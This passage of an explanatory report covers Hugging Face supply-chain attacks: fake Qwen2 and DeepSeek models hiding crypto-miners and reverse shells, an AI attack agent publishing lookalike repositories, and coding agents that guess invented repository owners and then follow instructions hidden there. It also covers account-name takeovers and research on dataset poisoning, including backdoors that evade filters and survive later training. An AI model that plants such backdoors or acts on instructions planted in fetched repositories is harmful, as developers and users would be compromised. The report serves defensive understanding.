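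Xie and colleagues also searched six stores more widely and found 3,509 lookalike apps. In a sample, 18.7% were malicious, a category that included phishing, spreading malware, publishing fake content and showing aggressive advertising. Some of these behaviours are much milder than stealing passwords, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the 10.4% for models on Hugging Face.

### Small Qwen2 models that mined cryptocurrency

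An attacker can use a derivative model's name to reach a particular group of people, as with the counterfeit Qwen2 models of autumn 2026. According to Antipov, Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories under seven Hugging Face accounts. The campaign began in September and came in two waves.

The repositories posed as small Qwen2 models for testing. The attacker targeted people who use the programs Xinference and GPUStack to run models on servers with graphics cards. These servers were worth more to the attacker than ordinary laptops because graphics cards are also useful for mining cryptocurrency.

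Posing as a test model was clever because people have little reason to care how good such a model is or who made it. Someone setting up a server may download a tiny one just to check that everything works, intending to delete it afterwards, and may not look at its page.

The most popular repository, "MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny", contained a script instead of a model. If a user allowed the repository to run its own code, the script installed a mining program, disguised it as part of the Linux operating system and restarted it whenever it stopped. The script also removed other people's mining programs, which would have competed for the same hardware. Some versions gave the attacker remote control of the server.

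Pluto Security discovered the first wave because the attacker had accidentally left backup files in a test account. Hugging Face and ModelScope removed the linked accounts after Pluto complained, but 19 more repositories appeared within days. The attacker later published a version that could break out of a container, the closed environment in which many servers run programs, and take over the machine hosting it. When Antipov's article appeared on 31 October, Hugging Face had blocked "qwen2-tiny", but a copy was still available under another account.

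The repository had 28,412 downloads by 28 October, though Pluto Security warns that this isn't the number of infected servers. Its name alone can't explain the count. The other 30 repositories also posed as small Qwen2 models, but all 31 together had a little over 32,000 downloads, so the others averaged perhaps 120 to 150 each. Automated systems may have requested "qwen2-tiny" repeatedly, as they do with genuine test models. The attacker may also have inflated the count.

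The attacker's earnings suggest that fairly few infections lasted. Pluto Security estimates that the attacker's main wallet received about $5,000 in a cryptocurrency called Pearl, or less than 20 cents for each download of "qwen2-tiny". Some infections may have been brief. The investigators saw nine machines, apparently from one cluster, start mining at the same time and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator had noticed.

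The attacker's identity is unknown. Pluto Security suspects a Chinese speaker who was after money, based on comments in the code, the times of activity and the servers rented from Alibaba Cloud.

*Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* describes another fake Qwen2 model, whose configuration file listed 24 layers and a width of 896, copied from the smallest Qwen2 model. The repository actually contained a program that would let a stranger control the user's computer. A real model of that shape has about half a billion weights and normally takes up about a gigabyte, so a much smaller file should make a visitor suspicious.

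### Fakes with no original to compare

The AI agent that published "llama-3.2-1b-tuned" in November 2026 wasn't imitating a particular repository. Meta has published a Llama 3.2 model with one billion weights, and anyone may retrain it and call the result "tuned". Someone searching for the original would find many similar names but no official version.

ThreatRoundup reports that JFrog traced the repository to ARTEX, an AI agent for attacking computer systems, which was running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Nobody has identified the person directing it. Of the account's 13 repositories, two posed as language models, nine tested how loading software handled malformed files, and two were for storing stolen data but were empty.

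The agent's second fake was "mistral-7b-utterance", named after a model from the French company Mistral. The name suggests a version retrained on speech or dialogue, but the repository had no weights. Before publishing it, the account changed its name from "hfusr5488184" to "akashdutta1030", which looks much more like a person's. The fake seems to have had a narrow target, because its code searched for folders and settings typical of one system for running models.

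JFrog found no victims, so the case is better evidence of how easily attackers can produce such names than of how well the names work. An agent can invent a plausible variant of any popular model's name and publish a repository under it within minutes. If the hub removes the repository, the agent can try another name.

An attacker can also use the name of a model that people expect but that doesn't exist yet. In *Malicious DeepSeek-R2 PyTorch Model Discovered Hosting XMRig Miner*, Peles describes a repository called "dtonala/DeepSeek-R2" that installed a cryptocurrency miner. DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was already popular, and people were waiting for its successor. The repository's file format was a possible warning sign, because DeepSeek publishes its models as safetensors files, which hold only weights, while this one used an older PyTorch format that can also run code.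 Mir2k's 12 empty repositories, also named after expected models, may have been preparation for the same trick.

Fakes of this kind catch people who want to be the first to try a new model. A rumour that the model is out makes the fake page more believable, and there is no official page to compare it with. Visitors can still check whether the company's usual account or website mentions the model.

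### Names that AI systems invent

A person who forgets which account a model belongs to will probably search for it, but an AI system may guess. If an attacker has registered the account it guesses, the system may download the attacker's files without anyone misreading or mistyping a name.

Spira and colleagues tested this with GitHub addresses. They gave six language models the names of 15 code repositories, without the owners' names, and asked for the command to download each one. Ten dated from 2025 and were trending on GitHub, and five were famous repositories from 2013 to 2018. Each model received the same request 100 times per repository, for 9,000 requests in total.

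The models gave the wrong owner in 92.4% of answers about the recent repositories but only 0.9% of answers about the old ones. The researchers think this is because the old repositories were in the models' training data and most of the recent ones weren't. They tested models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which are no longer the newest. Later models were probably trained on more repositories from 2025, but they should have the same problem with anything published after their training.

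A wrong answer is useful to an attacker only if the invented owner's name is free to register, as it was in 27% of the answers about recent repositories. The models often used the project's name as the owner's name. For a project called DeepTutor, all six models sometimes answered "deeptutor/deeptutor". An attacker could predict such an address without querying a model, and register matching accounts for new projects as they start trending.

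To test whether coding agents would act on these guesses, the researchers registered an invented owner's name and placed a harmless mock attack there. They asked six coding assistants to download the real project, 20 times for each setup. Depending on the assistant and its settings, it fetched the researchers' repository in 35% to 100% of attempts, and it also followed the instructions hidden inside in 20% to 65% of all attempts.

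Searching the web first mostly solved the problem. In tests with one assistant, Cursor CLI, 93.4% of the addresses were correct when it had searched and 0.9% when it hadn't. But it skipped the search about a third of the time. Whether it searched depended on the model and on small differences in wording, such as whether the prompt asked it to download a project or to print the command for downloading it.

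Other studies have found that models repeat the same invented names, which makes those names easier to exploit. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) asked five models to write code and checked it for software packages that don't exist. All five invented the same 104 package names. An attacker who registered one of these names, a technique called slopsquatting, could reach users of several companies' models.

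*Skills That Don't Exist* (2026) studied skills, sets of instructions that people install to teach an agent a task. In one of its experiments, the 500 most common invented names made up 57% of the cases. The researchers also published a harmless skill under a name that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, often made up. Claude Code recommended the skill, and when they told it to go ahead and install it, it found their version on GitHub and installed it.

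Spira and colleagues list Hugging Face among the sites where attackers could use invented addresses, but they tested only GitHub repositories and skills. Models from famous laboratories may be fairly safe, because their owners are easy to guess. For a ByteDance project from 2025, GPT-5.2 named the right owner 98% of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 did so every time. A dataset from a little-known researcher is more like the projects whose owners all six language models got wrong.

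Suppose someone asks an agent to train a model on a new dataset called "tidepool-chat", without saying who published it, and the agent guesses "tidepool-chat/tidepool-chat". The download fails with an error if nobody has registered that account, but if an attacker has registered it and uploaded a dataset under that name, the download succeeds and the agent may start training on it.

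## What happens when an abandoned account name is registered again?

On Hugging Face, people can usually register the name of a deleted account. Code that still refers to the old account then downloads the new owner's files, even though the address is correct. Security researchers took over names this way in 2023 and 2025, and in 2025 used them to run their own commands on Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. Nobody seems to have publicly confirmed a criminal attack of this kind.

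### When the owner deletes the account

*Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) describes two ways an old address can lead to a stranger's files. Both researchers work at Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The invented laboratory Bluefinch, which publishes its model at "bluefinch-ai/heron-7b", can illustrate both.

Suppose Heron is popular and other developers have written its address into their programs. Bluefinch then closes down and deletes its account. Heron disappears too, and any program that requests it gets a 404 "not found" error.

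Saraf and Balassiano found that the names of deleted accounts become available again. A stranger can therefore create a new organization called "bluefinch-ai" and upload a repository called "heron-7b". Requests for the old address then work again, but they fetch the stranger's files. People who already downloaded the original may also be at risk, because loading software often checks for a newer version when it starts, and the stranger's upload would look like one.

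Some developers will see the error, look into it and switch to another model. Others run their programs only occasionally and could miss the error if the stranger registers the name quickly. Even a developer who saw the error might dismiss it once it went away, since a temporary fault at the hub would look much the same.

### When the owner moves the model first

Suppose a larger laboratory, Kestrel, buys Bluefinch. Bluefinch transfers Heron to "kestrel-labs/heron-7b" and deletes its old account, which no longer seems needed. According to Hugging Face's *Repository Settings*, one person can make this transfer if they have admin rights in the first organization and at least write access to the second.

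This time the old address keeps working. Hugging Face redirects requests for it to the new address with status 307, so programs keep loading the real Heron and their developers have no reason to change anything. Publishers want this because they can't update every link that other people have copied. Wang, in *How can I share or mirror existing model I uploaded*, hesitated to transfer some models for this reason, then learned that the hub redirects old addresses automatically.

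The redirect lasts only until someone else claims the old address. If a stranger registers "bluefinch-ai" and uploads a model named "heron-7b", the hub sends that model instead of redirecting to Kestrel's.

| Stage | What "bluefinch-ai/heron-7b" returns after a deletion | What it returns after a transfer and a deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Before any change | The original Heron | The original Heron |
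| After Bluefinch's account has gone | An error (404) | The original Heron, through a redirect (307) |
| After a stranger has taken the name and uploaded a model | The stranger's files | The stranger's files |

A takeover after a transfer may arouse less suspicion because there is no interruption, according to SC Media's *Hugging Face model namespace reuse poses AI supply chain risk*.

Redirects used to be less reliable. A reply in the forum thread *How to change your username* describes a 2022 case in which an old address worked in a browser but not in Transformers, Hugging Face's main library for loading models. Hugging Face fixed a related fault that August. The fix helped users, but a program that breaks at least prompts its developer to update the address.

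A person who looked at the stranger's page might well become suspicious, because a repository's likes and download count move with it. Kestrel's page would keep Heron's figures, and the stranger's would start from zero. But a program that already has the address can use it without anyone opening the page.

Developers can test their own references by requesting each address and checking whether the account still exists. A 404 alone doesn't prove that a repository is gone, because Hugging Face also returns one for private repositories. If a repository was transferred, the warning signs are that its old address redirects to a different account and the old account no longer exists.

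### Takeovers on Google's and Microsoft's services

Many companies run open models through a cloud service instead of on their own machines. Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry both let customers deploy Hugging Face models from a catalogue with a few clicks. Saraf and Balassiano searched both catalogues for models whose publishers no longer had a Hugging Face account, and found several in each.

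On Vertex AI, a green check mark meant Google had verified that the service could run a model. Some models kept the mark after their publishers' accounts were gone. The researchers registered one of those account names and uploaded a new model under the old model's name. The new model contained a reverse shell, a program that connects the machine it runs on to an attacker's computer and lets the attacker run commands on that machine. Once Vertex AI had started the model, the researchers could run commands in the environment where it ran.

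The check mark was out of date. Google had presumably tested the original model, but customers who relied on the mark would have received files Google had never seen.

The damage would have depended on what else the attacker could reach. On Vertex AI, the researchers were inside a container with limited access to the rest of Google's cloud. On Azure AI Foundry, a second takeover gave them the same permissions as the service running the model. They describe this as an initial way into the customer's Azure environment. They don't report going further, and they removed the harmful code from the repositories after the tests.

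Saraf and Balassiano told Google about the risk in February 2025. Google now scans every day for models whose publishers have disappeared and marks them "verification unsuccessful", which stops customers from deploying them. This should catch most abandoned models, but an attacker might have up to a day to register the name before the next scan. The account would then exist again, and a check that looked only for missing accounts would find nothing wrong. Saraf and Balassiano don't say whether Google also checks for a change of owner. They also informed Microsoft and Hugging Face, but describe no similar change at either company, and wrote in September 2025 that the risk still existed.

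### Old addresses in thousands of projects

The same researchers searched GitHub for code that fetches models from Hugging Face and checked whether the account in each model's address still existed. Thousands of projects, including some well-known ones with many stars, referred to a model whose address a stranger could claim. Some of these models had disappeared, and others had moved but were still reachable through a redirect.

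It is hard to tell how many people this puts at risk, because Saraf and Balassiano don't say how many different models were involved. A single abandoned model from a popular tutorial could account for hundreds of projects. The risk also depends on where in a project the address appears. In a description page or an example, it does nothing until a reader copies it, but it is more dangerous as a program's default setting because everyone who doesn't choose a model will get that one.

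Other catalogues can pass the problem on to people who never use Hugging Face directly. Kaggle lists thousands of models from Hugging Face, and the researchers found several with addresses that anyone could claim. They don't report trying an attack there. Whether one would work presumably depends on how Kaggle gets the files, since a copy it saved before the takeover would still be the original.

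Copies on other sites can also prolong an attack. A copy of one malicious "timdedid" model was still available on Ollama after Hugging Face had disabled the original. A copy made during a takeover could likewise stay available after Hugging Face removed the original.

### The first warning, in 2023

The software security company Legit Security found this weakness before Unit 42 did. In October 2023 it published *Tens of Thousands of Developers Were Potentially Impacted* and called the attack "AIJacking". Its researchers renamed their own account from "high-rep-account" to "new-high-rep-account", saw that the hub redirected requests to the new name, and found that the old one was free to register. An owner can therefore expose users just by renaming the account, without deleting anything.

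To find other exposed accounts, the researchers needed names that people had stopped using. Hugging Face has no public archive of its history, so they used the Wayback Machine, which stores old copies of web pages. They collected the names of models the hub had listed on several past dates and requested each one to see whether it redirected. They found tens of vulnerable accounts and suspected there were many more, because the archive hadn't saved every page.

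Legit Security took over one of the old names, "sberbank-ai", which had become "ai-forever". The account's models had more than 250,000 downloads in total, but this doesn't show how many users the takeover could have reached, because requests that used the new name would still have gone to the real models. The Information's *Watch Out for Model Hijacking* reports a claim by Legit Security co-founder Liav Caspi that the attack could have corrupted hundreds of thousands of apps. Caspi seems to be counting every download as a separate app.

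Hugging Face replied that it already had a mechanism to retire the old names of its most popular models and datasets automatically. The mechanism hadn't retired "sberbank-ai", which the company added to a blocklist by hand after Legit Security's report. Caspi doubted that Hugging Face could keep blocking names by hand for less popular models. Hugging Face declined to comment to The Information. It advised users to request one exact version of a model so that the download would fail after a takeover. Legit Security heard nothing more and didn't know whether the company had changed its mechanism.

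### What Hugging Face does with old names now

Hugging Face doesn't seem to have published a rule on which old names people can register. The clearest recent statement is in *Your Space is My Zone* (Gu, Pu and colleagues, 2026), a study of applications hosted on model hubs, which says that Hugging Face lets people reuse the names of deleted accounts. Together with Unit 42's takeovers, this suggests that a deleted account's name becomes available unless it is on Hugging Face's blocklist. Nobody outside the company knows how popular an account has to be to get onto that list.

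The blocklist evidently had gaps in 2025. Strangers could register the names of some publishers whose models were in Google's and Microsoft's catalogues, and those models are unlikely to have been completely obscure. The automatic mechanism may have missed deleted accounts because it covered only renamed models, which is how Hugging Face described it, but that doesn't explain why it also missed "sberbank-ai", a renamed account.

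The rule for renamed accounts is even less clear. Hugging Face promises a redirect when someone renames or transfers a single repository. A user who replied in the forum thread *How to change your username* in July 2026 found no such promise for an organization that changes its name, and no statement of how long the hub keeps the old name unavailable. An organization could therefore change its name without knowing that other users might lose the redirect.

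Renaming an account can free its old name quickly. In December 2024, the owner of a personal account called "PramaLLC" wanted to give that name to a company's organization account. A Hugging Face employee renamed the personal account and told the owner that the organization could now take the name. This was sensible because the same people wanted both accounts, but it shows that the hub doesn't reserve every old name for its previous holder.

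Users can apparently change an account's name only once without help from staff. This limits how many names each account can abandon, but a single abandoned name is enough for an attacker.

### Pages that embed a deleted application

An attacker can also take over the web address of a Space, an application that a user hosts on Hugging Face. Other websites can use this address to embed the Space in their own pages.

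Hugging Face creates a Space's web address by joining the account name and the Space's name with a hyphen. If Bluefinch published a demonstration at "bluefinch-ai/heron-demo", its address would be "bluefinch-ai-heron-demo.hf.space". Account names can contain hyphens too, so a Space called "demo" in an account called "bluefinch-ai-heron" would have the same address. While both Spaces exist, the hub avoids a clash by adding random characters to the newer one's address.

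When Bluefinch deletes its demonstration, its address becomes free. A stranger who then creates "bluefinch-ai-heron/demo" gets that same address, with no random characters added. Websites that still embed the old demonstration then show the stranger's application, which could ask visitors for a password. Bluefinch may still have its account and might never learn about this. Reserving the names of deleted accounts wouldn't prevent it, because the stranger uses a name that nobody had registered before.

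Gu and colleagues examined 938,602 public Spaces on Hugging Face. Nearly half had a hyphen in their name or their account's name, and for 99.8% of these, someone could still register at least one account name that would produce the same web address. The researchers also counted 5,069 deleted Spaces over 30 days in April and May 2025.

Far fewer of these addresses would be useful to an attacker, because most deleted Spaces probably don't appear on any other website. Gu and colleagues used a search engine for web code and found 152 websites that embedded Spaces. Nine of them (about 6%) still embedded a deleted Space whose address a stranger could claim. The true number is probably higher, since the search engine covers only part of the web.

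The researchers tested attacks only on their own accounts and applications, and managed to contact eight of the nine websites. Hugging Face fixed several of the problems described in the study and paid the researchers $2,369 in rewards. The study doesn't specify whether the reuse of web addresses was one of the fixed problems.

### Registering a name before its future owner

Gu and colleagues also found an attack in which the victim registers the abandoned name. The attacker guesses what a company will call its account and its first Space, creates both, and obtains an access token for the Space. The attacker then deletes the Space and the account, but the token remains valid. If the company later creates an account and a Space with the same names, the attacker can use the token to open the Space, even if it is private.

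Each token lasts 24 hours, so the attacker would have to repeat the process every day until the company joined the hub. An attacker could guess the account name fairly easily by looking on GitHub for companies that hadn't joined yet, since 51% of the 8,462 organizations with a Space on Hugging Face had the same name as a GitHub organization. The Space's name is much harder to guess, because only 4.9% of the matching organizations' Spaces had the same name as one of the organization's GitHub repositories. The attack is therefore possible, but would probably fail against most companies.

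### No confirmed criminal takeover

The known takeovers of old account names on Hugging Face were tests by researchers. Neither Unit 42 nor Legit Security reports any malicious use, and SecurityWeek's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products* mentions none in its account of Unit 42's work. Investigators haven't linked the malware campaigns of 2026 to re-registered names either.

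This suggests that such attacks are uncommon, but the evidence is fairly weak because a takeover is hard to recognize afterwards. The address looks normal, and without a public archive of the hub, an investigator needs some other record showing that the account once belonged to someone else. An attacker could also delete the account after a few days, making the name available again.

Criminals may have found easier methods. Anyone can invent a lookalike name in a minute, whereas a takeover requires an abandoned name that people still use. But software can do most of the searching, as both research teams showed, and an attacker who finds such a name gets its existing users immediately, without faking downloads or likes.

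### Are datasets exposed too?

Datasets are almost certainly exposed in the same way, because an account on Hugging Face uses one name for its models, datasets and Spaces. Whoever took over "bluefinch-ai" could publish a dataset at "bluefinch-ai/heron-chat", and a training script that still used that address would fetch the new owner's data.

There is less direct evidence for datasets than for models. Legit Security states that the same technique works for both, but the takeovers it describes in detail involve models. Unit 42 tested only models and searched only for references to models. Nobody seems to have counted how many training scripts refer to a dataset whose publisher has left the hub. There may be quite a few, since students and researchers often publish datasets from personal accounts, and an address printed in a paper stays there after the paper's author has moved on.

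Some datasets are partly protected because their publishers have given them a DOI, a permanent identifier that papers can cite. According to the forum reply on account names, publishers normally can't rename or delete a repository with a DOI without Hugging Face's help. The person who replied found no explanation of what happens to such a repository when the whole organization changes its name.

An attacker would also have to make the replacement dataset work with the scripts that use it. A script might stop with an error if a column called "question" or "answer" were missing. After a transfer this is easy, because the original is still public at its new address and the attacker can copy it and change some of the rows. After a deletion, the attacker would need a copy saved earlier. A company that retrained its assistant every month with the same script could then receive the original rows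 one month and the altered ones the next, without seeing an error.

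## Could a poisoned dataset spread by these routes?

A poisoned dataset could probably spread through a lookalike name, a faked download count or a re-registered account, but there seems to be no confirmed case. In experiments, a few hundred bad examples were often enough to change a model's behaviour, and some filters missed nearly all of them. Criminals may prefer malware because stolen passwords bring in money sooner. Somebody may also have already poisoned a popular dataset without anyone noticing.

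### What the attacker needs

An attack using a poisoned post-training dataset depends on more steps than one using malware, which needs only one visitor to run a file. Someone has to choose the dataset and train a model on it. Enough of the bad examples have to survive any filtering to change the model, and the change has to last through any later training.

A false name or an inflated popularity count only makes a poisoned dataset more likely to be chosen. A re-registered account may also help the dataset get past filtering, because a team that checked the original data two years ago has little reason to check it again.

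### Getting the dataset chosen

According to Anthropic, getting bad examples into somebody's training data is harder for attackers than writing enough of them. An attacker who was certain that a laboratory would use a particular web page could make the page longer to include more bad examples.

An attacker who uploads a dataset to a model hub supplies all of it, so anyone who trains on it takes in as many bad examples as the attacker wanted. This gives the attacker more control than publishing a few pages on the open web and hoping that a laboratory collects them. *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark for poisoning attacks, treats model hubs as the realistic route: people download unverified datasets from sites such as Hugging Face and train their own assistants on them.

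It is unclear how often people train models on datasets from publishers they don't know. Researchers have counted 625 lookalike datasets on Hugging Face, but that doesn't show how many people trained models on them. A developer could also use a poisoned dataset without choosing it, because many post-training datasets combine several earlier ones. If a careful, well-known publisher included a poisoned dataset in such a mixture, its rows would reach people who trusted that publisher.

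The re-registration route can be cheap. Some large image datasets contain only a list of web addresses, and each user downloads the pictures separately. Whoever controls an address when a user downloads from it decides which picture that user gets. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated that they could have poisoned 0.01% of either of two such datasets, LAION-400M and COYO-700M, for $60. That is about 40,000 pictures in LAION-400M, the smaller of the two.

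### Getting past the filters

Simple filters can catch crude poisoning. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested two filters on a known attack that put the same strange word into every poisoned example. One filter compared word frequencies with those in normal data, and the other used a language model to review the examples. Both found every poisoned example.

The same filters failed against the researchers' own attack, which used datasets of short, ordinary-looking answers to make a model unusually positive about a chosen subject, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. Even when the researchers told the reviewing model what the attack promoted and how it worked, it flagged at most 5.8% of the examples.

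To see whether this helped, they trained GPT-4.1 on the remaining examples and asked it to name its favourites. It named Reagan 64% of the time, compared with 80% when they had removed a tenth of the examples at random. Having another model rewrite every answer lowered the figure only to 60%. They tested 11 such defences, and none reliably stopped the attack.

The setting favoured the attacker, because every example in most of the datasets was poisoned. The researchers didn't test whether people reading the data would notice anything wrong, and a fondness for Reagan is very different from a habit of writing insecure code. But the result shows that a dataset can pass a well-informed check and still change a model.

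A smaller share of bad examples can be just as hard to find. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 bad examples with 5,040 harmless ones in a set of mathematics problems. It then tested three programs set to flag the most unusual 2% of rows, and a language model that judged quality. Most set-ups found none of the bad examples, whereas flagging 2% of the rows at random would have caught about two.

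### How many bad examples it takes

The best-known experiments on how much poisoned data an attack needs are in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The experiments concern pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of general text.

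Souly and colleagues tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker needs to control a certain percentage of the training data. If so, larger models would be harder to poison, because they learn from more text. The team trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 bad documents into the training text. These documents planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Here, the trigger was a particular phrase, which made the model produce gibberish.

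The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed at every size with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

These numbers may not apply to a post-training dataset. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens (words or parts of words), longer than many question-and-answer examples. Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour, and Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found it harder to make models write insecure code or ignore their safety training. The largest model in the study was small by current standards.

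Souly and colleagues separately tested fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, using from 1,000 to 100,000 harmless examples. The number of bad examples again mattered much more than their share of the dataset. They got the same result with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's paid service.

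Other work on instruction data suggests that quite a small number of bad examples can be enough. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) concludes from earlier studies that tens of them can suffice, often less than 1% of the data. Souly and colleagues describe an experiment in which 100 examples made a model treat chosen words and phrases as negative. *PoisonForge* poisons about 1% of the data as standard, for instance 10 examples in a small dataset, and also tests 2%.

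Suppose a dataset holds 50,000 instructions with example answers, and an attacker has made 250 of them bad, or one in 200. Someone who read 100 randomly chosen rows would have about a 61% chance of seeing none of the bad ones, and might not recognize one if it came up.

If a developer adds 450,000 examples from other sources, the share of bad examples falls to 0.05%, but the model still trains on all 250. The extra data therefore gives little protection if the number of bad examples matters rather than their share. Training on a random tenth of the original dataset would help more, because only about 25 bad examples would be left.

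Sometimes, though, the share of bad examples seems to matter more than the number. In experiments by Draganov and colleagues, 2,000 bad examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Both are 40%, which would be 20,000 rows of the 50,000-row dataset. The difference may be due to the kind of behaviour. Clean examples rarely contain a backdoor's trigger, so they do little to correct the backdoor, but they may well weaken a general liking for something.

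An attacker who publishes a whole dataset can poison as much of it as necessary. But if developers mix it with a lot of other data, an attack that depends on the share of poisoned examples in the training data will probably fail.

There is less evidence about preference data. Each entry is a pair of answers to the same question, marked to show which is better, and training makes the model favour answers like the better one. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) notes that poisoning preference data has worked on large models in experiments. It also cites a theoretical analysis which found that an attacker who adds new pairs may need many of them.

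*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) derives mathematical limits on the amount of poisoned data needed and compares two common training methods. Its results assume idealized training, so they don't give a number for a real assistant. The 2026 paper adds that preferences affect the finished model less directly than the numerical rewards used in other kinds of training, so an attacker will find it harder to predict what poisoned preferences will do. But honest people often disagree about which answer is better, so a few odd judgements in a preference dataset wouldn't stand out.

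### Lasting through later training

Developers usually train a model in several stages, and a later stage can weaken what the model learned in an earlier one. When Souly and colleagues continued pretraining on clean text, one of their backdoors slowly faded.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found much more persistence in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. During pretraining, they planted a backdoor meant to make an agent run an attacker's command when it met a trigger. They then used three more stages of training, all on clean data, to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer.

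With a trigger that could occur in ordinary work, the attack on the largest model, which has 4 billion weights, succeeded for 92.0% of test prompts after the first clean stage and 92.7% after the last. Success fell from 13.1% to 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string of characters. Hu and colleagues counted a prompt as a success if the agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts, so the chance on any single attempt was lower.

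They also used 100 million tokens of bad data, 0.1% of the 100 billion total, while the 250 documents used by Souly and colleagues contained about 420,000. The attack still sometimes worked on the largest model at 500,000 tokens.

A poisoned dataset from a hub would plant a backdoor during fine-tuning, and such a backdoor can also partly survive later training on clean data. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) trained coding agents on 2,500 poisoned and 2,500 clean records of completed work, then on 5,000 clean ones. The clean training cut the success rate of a simple backdoor from 100% to 40% in a model with 7 billion weights, and to 49% in one with 3 billion. A backdoor designed to last still had success rates of 80% and 74%, respectively. Half of the first dataset was poisoned, so a backdoor from a dataset with a much smaller poisoned share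 might fade faster.

*AI models can acquire backdoors from surprisingly few malicious documents*, Briefly's repost of a press report on the study by Souly and colleagues, is more reassuring. It reports that 50 to 100 good examples made a backdoor much weaker and that 2,000 almost removed it, and concludes that companies' normal safety training would largely fix the problem. This seems too optimistic, because the good examples showed the model how to ignore the trigger, and a developer who doesn't know about the backdoor can't write such examples.

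Later training protects small teams the least. A large laboratory may follow one dataset with several more stages of training, but a small team that downloads a finished model and trains it on a single dataset from the hub often stops there, so the bad examples are part of the last thing the model learns.

### Why people would notice malware sooner

Malware has to do something on a computer, and investigators can examine what it did. When HiddenLayer found the fake Privacy Filter, its researchers could read the loader and tell users which files were dangerous to run. Hugging Face's monitoring detected the July 2026 intrusion, and the company then reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events.

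Downloading a poisoned dataset produces no such events, and a malware scanner finds no harmful program in it.

The finished model may also do well on ordinary tests. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, the poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean one. Without the trigger, the poisoned models never ran the attacker's command on a standard set of command-line tasks, so a tester who didn't know the trigger would have seen no sign of the poisoning in these tests.

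0DIN, a programme that rewards people for finding flaws in AI models, also notes that the effects of a poisoned dataset can take a long time to appear. A developer may update the training data only once a quarter or once a year, then train and test the model before releasing it. By the time users see strange answers, the dataset may be gone from the hub. The developer would have to work out that the answers came from bad data rather than an ordinary mistake, then find the poisoned dataset among all those used in training.

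### No confirmed case

There seems to be no confirmed public case of someone poisoning a dataset's examples and publishing it on a model hub under a false identity. The researchers who counted 625 lookalike datasets reported deceptive names, not poisoned rows. In July 2026, MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, rated the publishing of poisoned datasets as "Demonstrated", but the publishing of poisoned models and agent tools as "Realized", its label for methods used in real attacks.

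The catalogue rates data poisoning in general as "Realized", but that entry is much broader and includes attackers who manipulate user feedback or break into a company's training system.

In the blog post *I poisoned a Hugging Face dataset* (2026), one person claims to have done this as a test, uploading 1,050 code samples in October 2025, 50 of them with a hidden flaw, under a description copied from a popular dataset. According to the post, the dataset had 2,400 downloads in six months, and Hugging Face removed it within 48 hours of the author's report. The author doesn't know whether anyone trained a model on it.

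No independent evidence supports this story, and some details count against it. The post says Hugging Face's `datasets` library runs code from a repository by default, but according to trackr.live's *The Hugging Face Breach Is a Dataset-Pipeline RCE Wearing an AI Costume*, the library dropped support for such scripts in July 2025, three months before the supposed upload. The post's author also couldn't find a way to look at sample rows before downloading, although dataset pages on the hub have a viewer for this. The story could still be true, since nothing would have prevented the upload.

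Attackers have published malicious datasets, but the known ones used code to attack computers. trackr.live cites a study that monitored more than 176,000 datasets on Hugging Face and found nine with malicious loading scripts. The dataset that started the July intrusion also ran code.

Articles about data poisoning sometimes blur this difference. Vectra AI's *Data poisoning*, an explainer from a security company, calls the threat "no longer theoretical". Its two examples are an experiment with medical text and the malware that reached first place on Hugging Face in May 2026, which didn't poison any training data. It also says that none of the surveys and analysts' reports it checked gives a figure for how often poisoning happens.

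### How likely is it?

Such attacks are probably rare. A thief can use a stolen password or cryptocurrency wallet the same day. Somebody who poisons a dataset may wait months without learning whether anyone trained on it, which model resulted or where it is running. An attacker who does learn this still has to find a way to profit from the model's behaviour.

The most valuable targets are also hard to reach. Hu and colleagues studied pretraining because they assume that post-training data is usually private, carefully selected and safe. That assumption is plausible for the largest laboratories, which can pay people to write examples and test several versions of a dataset. But outside contractors write some of that data, and an attacker might be among them. Souly and colleagues note that researchers have studied this possibility less than poisoning through the public web.

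The argument is weaker for everyone else. A student or a small company may train on whatever dataset looks popular and check only whether the resulting assistant works. Automated systems may check even less, especially a coding agent that guesses a dataset's address. Models trained this way have fewer users, but a backdoor in one company's customer-service assistant could be very useful to someone attacking that company.

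An attacker could also benefit without stealing anything. *PoisonForge* covers attacks that make a model insert content the attacker has chosen when it performs one kind of task and behave normally otherwise. A dishonest company could use this to get its product recommended, much as companies now pay for fake reviews. The company wouldn't need to know which models had learned from the dataset, and could profit from any that became popular.

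The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that attacks haven't happened. If attackers had poisoned ten datasets, and each had a 5% chance of being discovered and publicly reported, there would still be about a 60% chance of no public report. The same lack of reports would be quite reassuring for malware, which is much more likely to be discovered.

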